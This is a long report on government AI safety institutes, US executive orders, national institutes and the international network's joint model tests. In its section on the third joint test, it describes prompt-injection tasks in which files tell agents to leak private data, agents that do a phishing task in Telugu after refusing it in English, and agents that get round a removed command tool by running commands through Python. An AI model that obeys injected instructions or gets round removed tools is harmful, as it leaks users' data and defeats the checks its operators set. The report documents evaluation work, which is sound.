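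No law established the institute, so a commerce secretary could rename it, redirect it or close it. Members of both parties have tried to change that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, includes a section on the institute. Obernolte also sponsored the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), whose stated purpose is to maintain American leadership in developing and evaluating AI. The committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

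The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still decide the institute's actual funding in a separate vote each year. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Obernolte thinks the institute probably needs close to $100 million a year, five times what his bill would authorise. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed at a House hearing that it could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

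### New management and new work

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This removed the instructions the institute had been set up to carry out and ended the companies' duty to report. Kelly and a few others left, but Reich said in March that most of the staff hired under Biden were still there.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "re-established" the institute, in NIST's wording, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its later work showed little of the founding mandate's concern with discrimination and privacy. It concentrated on security flaws in American models and on how Chinese models compared with American ones. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

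The comparisons with China were new work that Harris had not mentioned in London. For example, the 2026 assessments placed DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 behind the leading American models. These assessments help the government judge how long an American lead will last, but they also suit an administration that wants to show American companies winning. The British institute tested the same two models separately, which makes the overall result easier to trust.

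The institute also writes guidance for other testers, including NIST AI 800-2 on evaluating AI models. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *Uplift* is how much a model helps a person compared with working without it, as in the British institute's experiment with non-experts. The title uses "SI" because Trump ordered agencies to call AI "superintelligence".

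Evaluation work at NIST has also been growing in other ways. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a service that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

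This activity makes it harder to interpret a report from early November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the institute as "tiny", with no permanent leader and staff reporting to the White House, and said it had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift came out about two weeks later, so the institute was still publishing something. But the draft is a guide to testing, which outsiders can use without learning what the government has found in any particular model. If the staff answer to the White House, readers also have more reason to wonder whether politics affects which results the institute publishes.

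### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a new order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mainly with cybersecurity, and its third section sets up a way for the government to see powerful models early.

Under this process, agencies first develop classified benchmarks of how well models can hack, and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, then decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose these partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

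The 30 days can therefore end before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's 30 days could start on 1 September.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security and red-team results | May give the government early access to a model |
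| Which models | Initially, mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those the NSA director designates |
| Main risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| NIST's part | Writes the guidelines for testing | Agencies in the lead consult it |

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, lead the work. They must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, when they design the benchmarks and the framework. But the order does not mention the institute, and its list of officials whom the NSA director must consult before designating a model includes neither the secretary nor NIST.

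Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that this left NIST "relegated to a consultative role". They also point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. For example, it does not require anyone to test whether a model's safeguards work or to tell the developer what to fix. They found it unclear whether the new process would connect with the institute's testing or run alongside it. The institute had signed its latest agreements with developers only a month before the order, so a developer might have to deal with two groups of government testers.

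The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns Congress that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money. But it says the administration had made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies may therefore not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

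The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to giving the NSA director so much of the process. The same official helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra check would take time, though, and the developer offers the model for at most 30 days.

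### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. Wang (2026) adds in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed what the tests would measure or when companies would start using the framework.

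The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret, since developers could train models to do well on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses matter. Those reasons apply less to the rules on who takes part and which agency does what.

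Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute does much of the testing or hardly any. Its staff have the experience to do it, and its 2026 agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings. Reporting to the White House might mean that the staff now work on the framework directly, or equally that the White House wants closer control of a body it has otherwise passed over.

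### Why it survived

The institute faced an unfriendly administration from January 2025, and its survival suggests it had supporters who cared little about Bletchley. Reich predicted in March 2025 that tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks would be as useful to Trump as they had been to Biden. He also thought companies wanted the tests so they could say they were "not grading our own homework" and might be better protected if something went wrong. To his knowledge, no company had left the voluntary arrangement.

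But keeping an institute is easier than founding one, so the people who kept this one might never have proposed it. Its small staff was already in place, and a new name let Lutnick present the institute as his own.

Order 14409 gives a better idea of what Trump's officials would have built themselves. When they designed a system for examining frontier models, they put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. Without the summit or an institute, the American government would therefore probably still have been testing models for hacking ability by 2026, but mostly in secret. It might not have had a civilian body that published results and compared its methods with those of other countries.

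By the end of 2026, the institute was publishing less, and its cooperation with foreign partners was under strain. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the United States as a member of the network. But two months later, the British institute temporarily lost access to American companies' new models because of the White House's request to those companies.

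## Did the summits lead other countries to found institutes?

The summits probably led several countries to found institutes sooner, but few governments seem to have founded one mainly because of a summit. Australia comes closest, because its ministers said they were keeping a promise made at Seoul. The EU's AI Office was the least influenced by the summits, because the EU began designing it two years before Bletchley. In most other cases, the summits' influence is hard to separate from the influence of Britain's example.

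Attending a summit was not enough to lead a country to found an institute. In October 2024, almost a year after 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, Araujo and colleagues counted only six of them with anything like a safety institute. All six had also joined the smaller session on testing at Bletchley, so they were probably among the most interested countries to begin with.

| Body | Founded | Summit nearest in time | Earlier body | Budget or staff | Position in late 2026 |
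|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | Bletchley, a few months before | None, but planned since 2021 | €46.5m to start, about 60 staff by March 2026 | Regulator with a safety unit |
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Bletchley, three months before | None, but housed in an existing agency | About 30 staff in March 2026 | Working and due to expand |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Seoul, the same month | Digital Trust Centre, 2022 | About A$11m a year | Working |
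| France | By autumn 2024 | Seoul, a few months before | Unclear | Unclear | Founding member of the network |
| Canada | Funded April 2024, in the network by November | Seoul, between the two dates | Unclear | C$50m | Funds research with Britain |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Seoul, six months before | None, but part of a state laboratory | At least 30 staff planned | Working |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Delhi, three months after | None, but part of a ministry | A$29.8m over four years | Working on its first projects |
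| Germany | 31 August 2026 | Delhi, six months before | Two existing agencies form its core | Unclear | In its first phase |

Kenya, India and China are missing from the table because none of them had a government institute of this kind when the network was founded in November 2024.

### The EU and Singapore

The summits contributed least to the founding of the AI Office. Its main job is to regulate AI under the AI Act, and the EU would have needed a regulator whether or not Britain held a summit. The summits probably did affect the office's role abroad. CSIS reported that, around the time of the Seoul summit, the EU suggested the office would also serve as its safety institute. In July 2024 the office held a technical dialogue with the American institute, and without the summits it would have had fewer foreign bodies to work with.

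The summits may have changed what Singapore's Digital Trust Centre does, though they didn't create it. The centre started in 2022 with $37 million. The government named it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and the summit probably explains the timing. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had really come to resemble the British and American institutes. According to Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, it has since become one of the more active members of the network and has an annual budget of around A$11 million.

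### Japan

In May 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process as president of the G7. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. In an official presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists the process and the Bletchley summit as background to its founding, which it describes as "following" them.

The timing points more to Bletchley, since Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute in December 2023, a month after the summit. According to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, Kishida said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Japan needed an organisation to research evaluation methods and create standards. The institute was also meant to coordinate with its British and American counterparts. It opened on 14 February, a few weeks later than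 planned. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from the economy ministry, METI, also attributes the decision to growing international interest.

All seven G7 countries took part in the Hiroshima process, but Germany did not found an institute until 2026 and Italy does not seem to have founded one. Taking part was therefore not enough by itself to lead a country to found an institute, although Japan led the process and so had more reason than Germany or Italy to follow it up.

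Some of the work would have gone ahead anyway. Japanese officials began comparing their AI guidelines with NIST's in January 2024, before the institute opened, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). National laboratories also had experts on AI safety, and without Bletchley, Japan might have left the subject to those laboratories for another year or two. The summit probably had more effect on when Japan founded an institute, and on its decision to have a single named one, than on whether anyone in Japan worked on AI safety.

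### South Korea, Canada and France

South Korea announced its institute in May 2024, the month it co-hosted the Seoul summit, and founded it in November, the month the network first met. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives both dates and adds that the institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, an existing state laboratory, with plans for at least 30 staff. (The budget it gives, 10 to 20 million won a year, must be a mistake, because that is less than $15,000.) Both dates match the international meetings so closely that the summits very likely set the timetable. The dates are weaker evidence of whether South Korea would have founded an institute eventually. It had joined the testing session at Bletchley, and it already had a laboratory that could house a small team cheaply.

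Canada's deputy prime minister announced the C$50 million for the institute on 7 April 2024, six weeks before the Seoul summit, in a speech titled "securing Canada's AI advantage". The title suggests the institute was partly an addition to a package for the Canadian AI industry. On 20 May, the day before the summit opened, Britain and Canada published a partnership on the science of AI safety. Araujo and colleagues had still seen no public news of the institute by October, but Canada was represented at the network's launch in November. The launch may have hurried officials along, as summits often do.

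France had an AI Evaluation Centre by the autumn of 2024, with no clear public budget. Araujo and colleagues noted that the French government emphasised innovation more than the British and American governments did, and wondered whether France would start a second wave of institutes with that emphasis at its summit in February 2025.

Britain, South Korea and France each had a testing body, or had announced one, before they hosted a summit. This suggests that hosting a summit encourages a country to found an institute more than attending one does, because a host needs something to show its guests. But the countries that volunteer to host may also be the ones that already care about testing AI.

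### Australia

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and its assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025. The transcript, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025), contains the most direct statement by any government that a summit led it to found an institute. Charlton said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" and was now doing so. Ayres also called it a commitment from Seoul.

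The Seoul text contains no such promise. The ministers may have been thinking of something Australian officials had said privately, or they may have misremembered. Either way, a government may act on a promise it believes it made. The ministers' account is fairly believable because, although politicians like to be seen keeping promises, Ayres and Charlton could have taken more credit by presenting the institute as their own idea.

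The summits play a smaller part in internal briefings. In *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), released under freedom of information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that the announcement would "reaffirm" Australia's commitment to international cooperation as a signatory of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. But officials described the institute as a key part of the country's approach to regulating AI, which the government was about to set out in a National AI Plan. The government announced the institute during Australia's AI Week, seven days before the plan was due. The department blacked out large parts of the briefings, so it may have given ministers other reasons.

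The 18-month delay is hard to explain if the summit was the main cause. Probably the Seoul commitment kept an institute on the government's agenda, and the National AI Plan got it funded. The summit would still deserve real credit, since without it the plan might have relied on existing regulators.

The institute is a branch of the ministry, with four teams and no legal powers. It has A$29.8 million for its first four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, doubts this is enough and compares it with the roughly A$460 million Britain allocated to its own institute in its 2025 spending review.

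### Signing at Seoul and joining the network

If the Seoul summit led governments to found institutes, the countries that signed its Statement of Intent should have them and most other countries should not. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed its founding members in a mission statement on 21 November 2024, six months after Seoul, and that list can be compared with the list of signatories.

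| | Founding member of the network | Not a founding member |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States | Germany, Italy |
| Did not sign | Kenya | India, China and most other countries |

Nine of the 11 signatories became founding members, but by the time of the summit seven of those nine already had an institute or had named the body that would serve as one. Signing required nothing new of those seven, and it can't have caused a decision they had already made.

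The other four signatories, Australia, France, Germany and Italy, are the better test. France had its evaluation centre within months, though it may have been planning the centre already. Australia took 18 months and Germany just over two years. Italy does not seem to have founded an institute. If signing put pressure on governments, it worked slowly and not in every country.

Kenya joined the network with neither a signature nor an institute. The mission statement describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which allowed for a country that could send officials but had no testing body. The network wanted to involve countries "in all regions of the world", and Kenya was the only African member, so the other members had a reason to invite it. Japan's institute exchanged views with Kenyan officials in the year to March 2026, but Kenya does not appear to have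 set up an institute since joining. Australia also had no institute during its first year in the network.

### Germany's late start

Germany was slow to take an interest. At Bletchley, its government only took note of the British institute, and Germany did not join the network when it started. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council decided to found an institute.

Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, write that the decision implements Germany's commitment under the Seoul statement. The statement does support founding institutes, but they are outside lawyers, so their reading is weaker evidence of motive than a minister's. It also does not explain why Germany waited two years to do something it had already agreed to support.

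The events of 2026 explain the date better. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says the issue gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against Germany's financial system. A preview version of Mythos had completed the British institute's simulated network attack that April. The National Security Council took the decision, which also suggests that ministers were thinking more about security than about an earlier summit text.

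Germans also worried about falling behind. When the 2026 edition of the Report came out, Antonio Krüger, the head of Germany's main AI research centre, called for a German institute and said that other major AI nations were "one step ahead" (DFKI, *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, 2026). Krüger had contributed to the Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, so the summit indirectly gave him an occasion to call for an institute. After the June decision, Bitkom (2026), the association of the German digital industry, said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France.

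The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August without a ceremony or photo opportunity, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). So far it exists partly on paper. Two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, form its core, which the German security company Fame Systems calls "virtual" in *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Three days after the opening, Wählisch wrote that four cities were still competing to host the institute. The government also had yet to settle the institute's mandate, its relationship with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

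### India and China

India and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither was a founding member of the network. In India, people discussing AI policy in 2024 accepted that safety mattered but were more interested in what AI would do for health, education and farming. Araujo and colleagues thought institutes that emphasized AI's benefits more might appeal to such countries.

China is the clearest case of a country that took part in the Bletchley summit and then pursued its own approach. Its AI Safety Network was hardly an institute. The network had no website in Chinese, which suggests that its members were mostly addressing foreigners. Araujo and colleagues could not establish whether the projects on its English website were joint work or things its members would have done anyway. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed an international AI organisation based in Shanghai.

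### What the smaller institutes have produced

Singapore's most widely useful result is probably the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of priorities for technical research on AI safety. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments developed it at a conference in Singapore, according to the resources page that also carries Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*. Nobody has to follow the list, but it can help funders choose between projects. Singapore has also run contests in which teams from several countries try to make models misbehave in different languages, which can reveal problems that testers working only in English can miss.

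Canada's institute helped start the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British institute. The two institutes announced it together in July 2025 with about £15 million. Canada can therefore claim some credit for the fund's first 60 grants.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's main technical product is a free tool for testing AI systems, which it published with the source code in September 2025. Companies can adapt the tool to their needs or use it to check a system against the institute's guides, which cover matters such as harmful output. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the tool as the institute's own development. It also reports a cooperation agreement with Anthropic and many guides, including one for companies' chief AI officers.

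A week later, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, was much harsher. It said the institute had too few people and resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. The institute had paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool that detects harmful output, apparently the same one, and had published it under its own name. It had likewise given other countries test data made by a national research institute. The plan also said the institute had not examined models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions, and blamed a shortage of staff and money. It concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies.

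The Cabinet Office had a reason to be harsh, since it was arguing for a bigger institute with a larger role for itself. But the institute's own report supports much of the criticism. The institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time, and called itself a "virtual organization" that had trouble acting quickly because so many government bodies were involved; ten ministries and five agencies had founded it. Until 2026, Japan's institute wrote guidance and represented the country abroad but did very little testing of frontier models.

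That may be changing. In October 2026 the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, a two-day meeting of about 30 researchers and engineers. The South Korean team presented its work on evaluating models and on attacking models that handle more than text (Akinai, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). The workshop was modest, but it indicates that both institutes have technical staff with work to compare.

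Australia's institute is newer still. Officials planned to have it testing models by the end of April 2026. Its first known projects, in July, were research partnerships, one on the risks of AI agents interacting with each other and one on making systems follow their users' goals.

### Why the idea spread

Other countries probably founded institutes more to imitate Britain than because of anything their governments signed. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the German institute was modelled on the British one, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). In December 2025 Japan's governing party urged the government to use the British institute as its benchmark. On the same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, to match Britain.

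Bletchley's role in this is less obvious. Without the summit, Britain would probably still have had a similar institute and other countries could have copied it, though they might have taken longer to notice it. The summit brought officials from 28 countries to see what a government testing team could do and gave their leaders a reason to ask whether they needed one too. The speed of Japan's decision fits this explanation well, but Germany's decision doesn't, because by 2026 the British institute was famous for its own work.

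Governments that copied the name "institute" did not all set up the same kind of body. The Japanese Cabinet Office sorts other countries' bodies into three types: those that test models themselves (Britain and the United States), those that write and enforce rules (the EU and France), and those that rely on open-source tools and outside researchers (Singapore, Canada and South Korea). The grouping is rough, and it puts France with the regulators although France's body was set up to evaluate models. But it helps explain why a government could found an "institute" so cheaply, since a team that writes guidance and works with universities costs far less than one that tests unreleased models.

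Wanting a seat in the network seems to have been a weaker motive for founding an institute, because Kenya and Australia got seats without one. It may still have influenced what governments said their institutes were for. Germany wanted its institute to encourage exchanges with other countries, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and Australian officials planned for theirs to attend a network meeting ten days after the announcement. Foreign partners are especially valuable to a small institute because it can't test everything itself.

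Domestic worries seem to matter most once a government has to pay for serious work. Japan founded its institute within months of Bletchley, but gave it only ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget. A year later the figure was ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much, when Takaichi said that anxiety about AI safety was rising and the government was worried about AI-driven cyberattacks. The institute plans to have 60 staff within a year and 100 within three, half of what Takaichi asked for. The summits still have some influence, because Takaichi also told ministers in the same instructions to bring an AI summit to Japan as soon as possible.

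## What has the international network of institutes produced?

By December 2026 the network had published three joint tests of AI models, a list of principles its members agree on, and a 20-page guide for people who test language models. Almost all of this work is about how to run a test well, and it does not establish whether any particular model is safe enough to release.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

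Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, announced the "launch" of the network during the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The announcement was premature, since the governments had signed only a statement of intent. The U.S. Department of Commerce named the British, Japanese, Canadian and Singaporean institutes and the European AI Office in its description of the plan. Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea had joined them by the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 with the United States as chair.

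The members adopted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), which presents the network as building on the Seoul text. The statement sets out four areas of work: research on risks, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and helping countries in every region take part. The members qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each can decide how much to do and share.

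They also agreed on an agenda for research into synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound, video and text. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* reports that governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for it:

| Donor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8 million for one year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
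| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia's national science agency | About $1.4 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and foundations | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The pledges total $11.3 million counting one year of South Korea's money, or $16.7 million counting all four years. But the USAID money was for AI work in developing countries generally, and synthetic content was only part of that. The Trump administration began dismantling USAID about two months later, so the agency's pledge, the largest for a single year, may never have paid for much of this research.

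The network's joint statement on risk assessment was less concrete and set out principles that few people would dispute. The members agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

### Partnerships that came first

Several pairs of members were already cooperating before the network first met. Britain reached agreements with the American institute and Singapore in November 2023, and with Canada on the eve of the Seoul summit. The Americans had begun technical work with Japan and the EU's AI Office. Pairs have continued to work together outside the network. The British and American institutes, for example, have written a joint paper on analysing the records of AI tests.

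The United States, Britain and Singapore led the network's first joint test. They had been planning to work together on testing for a year, and would probably have run something like it without the network. The later tests seem less likely to have happened without it, because they needed people who could judge a model's answers in Farsi, Kiswahili or Telugu, and any two institutes were unlikely to have speakers of all these languages. Kenya had no institute, so governments choosing partners one at a time might well have passed it over.

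### The first two joint tests

In October and November 2024, the three lead institutes each ran the same public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to find out whether they would get the same results. Two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but that didn't matter much for this purpose.

Teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States at first got different results when they tested a model on a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's team measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain's 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. They shared their code, read the model's answers together and found that they had set different limits on the length of its answers and used different methods to extract the final number. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International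 Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

A reading test produced a bigger gap, though this time no team had made a mistake. The British team scored the model at 73.3, Singapore's at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7, far enough apart that someone who saw only the scores could have thought they came from three different models. The Americans had given the model more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, while the other two teams had used basic instructions.

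The network released its second test at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the main part, in which members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The members produced 6,000 new prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked its grades.

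The automatic grades looked broadly similar across languages, but the human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A tester who relied on the automatic grades could have wrongly concluded that the safeguards worked about equally well in every language.

Britain led a second part on hacking. Its team ran 40 tasks ten times each in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a private French benchmark ten times each. Having learned from the first test, the teams agreed on their instructions and software beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time and made the results easier to compare.

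The United States helped analyse the hacking results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full report on the multilingual part, does not list the United States among the participants, possibly because it worked only on the hacking part.

### AI agents in nine languages

The network published its third test in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues call it the largest so far. They list every member except the United States as a participant, although the hacking part of the test used code from the American institute.

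This test covered AI agents, which can use tools such as email and take many steps by themselves. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Members translated 156 tasks and 132 tools from English into eight languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to send money caused no harm.

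| Situation | Tasks | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | 93 | The user asks for someone else's chat history | The agent refuses |
| Harmless request, hidden instruction | 38 | A file the agent reads contains an order to send private data to a stranger | The agent does the job and ignores the order |
| Harmless request with a hidden risk | 25 | One of the tweets the user wants to post contains a password | The agent leaves out the password or asks first |

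Model A was a large closed model and Model B a smaller open-weight one, but Seah and colleagues do not name either. Human annotators read each agent's steps and final answer and marked the task as a pass or a fail. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks marked as a pass.

Two other models, C and D, judged the same work. A judge's *discrepancy rate* is the share of tasks, among those the humans could classify, on which it disagreed with them about whether the agent had passed.

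Where a language team gave only separate results for different kinds of task, the table below shows an average. The Telugu figures are approximate.

| Language | Team | Model A's pass rate | Model B's pass rate | Judge C's discrepancy rate | Judge D's discrepancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore | 57% | 24% | 16% | 25% |
| Japanese | Japan | 52% | 25% | Not given | Not given |
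| French | France | 51% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 51% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48% | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Farsi | Canada | 47% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Korean | South Korea | 40% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 39% | 27% | 43% | 55% |
| Telugu | Canada | 33% | 14% | 35–40% | 35–40% |

Model A did best in English and worst in Telugu. Both agents refused in English to pose as a phone company and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN, but did it when asked in Telugu. The South Korean team compared matching English and Korean results and found 50 cases where the agent passed only in English, against nine where it passed only in Korean. Model B, by contrast, did better in French, Hindi and Mandarin than in English.

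A low pass rate doesn't always mean that an agent is dangerous. An agent can fail a harmless task because it leaks a password or because it can't work its tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. Mistaking an incapable agent for a safe one is more worrying. Agents resisted some hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team thought this was only because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, they will become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

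The number of tasks is also small, and each result comes from a single run. Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions in Kiswahili, but only about four of the same 13 in English and one in Mandarin. The difference could come from the language, the translation or the annotators' judgement. Seah and colleagues say the exercise was mainly about method, and they treat patterns of behaviour as more informative than exact percentages, which seems right.

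The judges were usually too lenient. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The summary gives discrepancy rates of 15% to 36% for Judge C and 23% to 41% for Judge D. Some of the language teams reported higher rates. The Australian team attributed part of its high figures to tasks that humans could not classify, which the other teams were supposed to leave out. Even the lower range is too high to rely on these judges alone.

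The Canadian team also tried a small model that screens requests before they reach the agent. It flagged at least 96% of the harmful prompts in Farsi and Telugu. The team gave no figure for how many harmless requests the model would block, which a company would also need to know.

### Hacking tests and their settings

Britain led the other part of the third test, in which British, EU and Australian teams studied how test settings affect hacking scores. They used two open models, E and F, and tasks in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or solving a puzzle. They ran each task ten times and then changed one setting at a time.

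The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. In one comparison, Model E solved 68% of tasks on the easier benchmark and 11% on the harder one, while Model F solved 57% and 8%. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had little effect. When the teams removed the tool for running system commands, for example, the agents often ran the commands from inside a Python program instead.

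Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At higher temperatures, Model E tried more varied approaches and solved fewer tasks, while Model F's success barely changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, so a tester who read only that list would adjust the temperature for the wrong one.

Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Model E often used up its tokens repeating itself, and Model F tended to stop early. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might benefit more. A report from the British institute a year later supported that warning, finding that such limits affect how capable newer models look.

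Some failures were the testers' fault. One task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of those tasks could still be solved another way, but the scores probably understate what the models could do. These findings were the most useful part of the exercise for other testers, who can check their own tests for the same faults.

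### The change of name

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to a fuller focus on the science of measuring AI, and announced that Britain would become the network's coordinator.

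By then the joint tests were already mostly about measurement, so the new name describes the work better than the old one. But the American government's reasons for taking part had also changed. TIME reported that at the first meeting Raimondo warned against advancing AI as quickly as possible without thinking of the consequences. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) listed the American institute's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

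Governments declared their shared ambition to develop the network at the Seoul summit, before the American institute chaired the first meeting in November 2024. The same notice credits the institute with founding the network that November.

As coordinator, Britain was responsible in 2026 for turning the members' discussions into written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published that February, lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report enough detail for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. It also lists five questions the members had not agreed on, including how to test a whole product as well as the model inside it. Singapore AISI later took up that question in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026).

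### The first guidance

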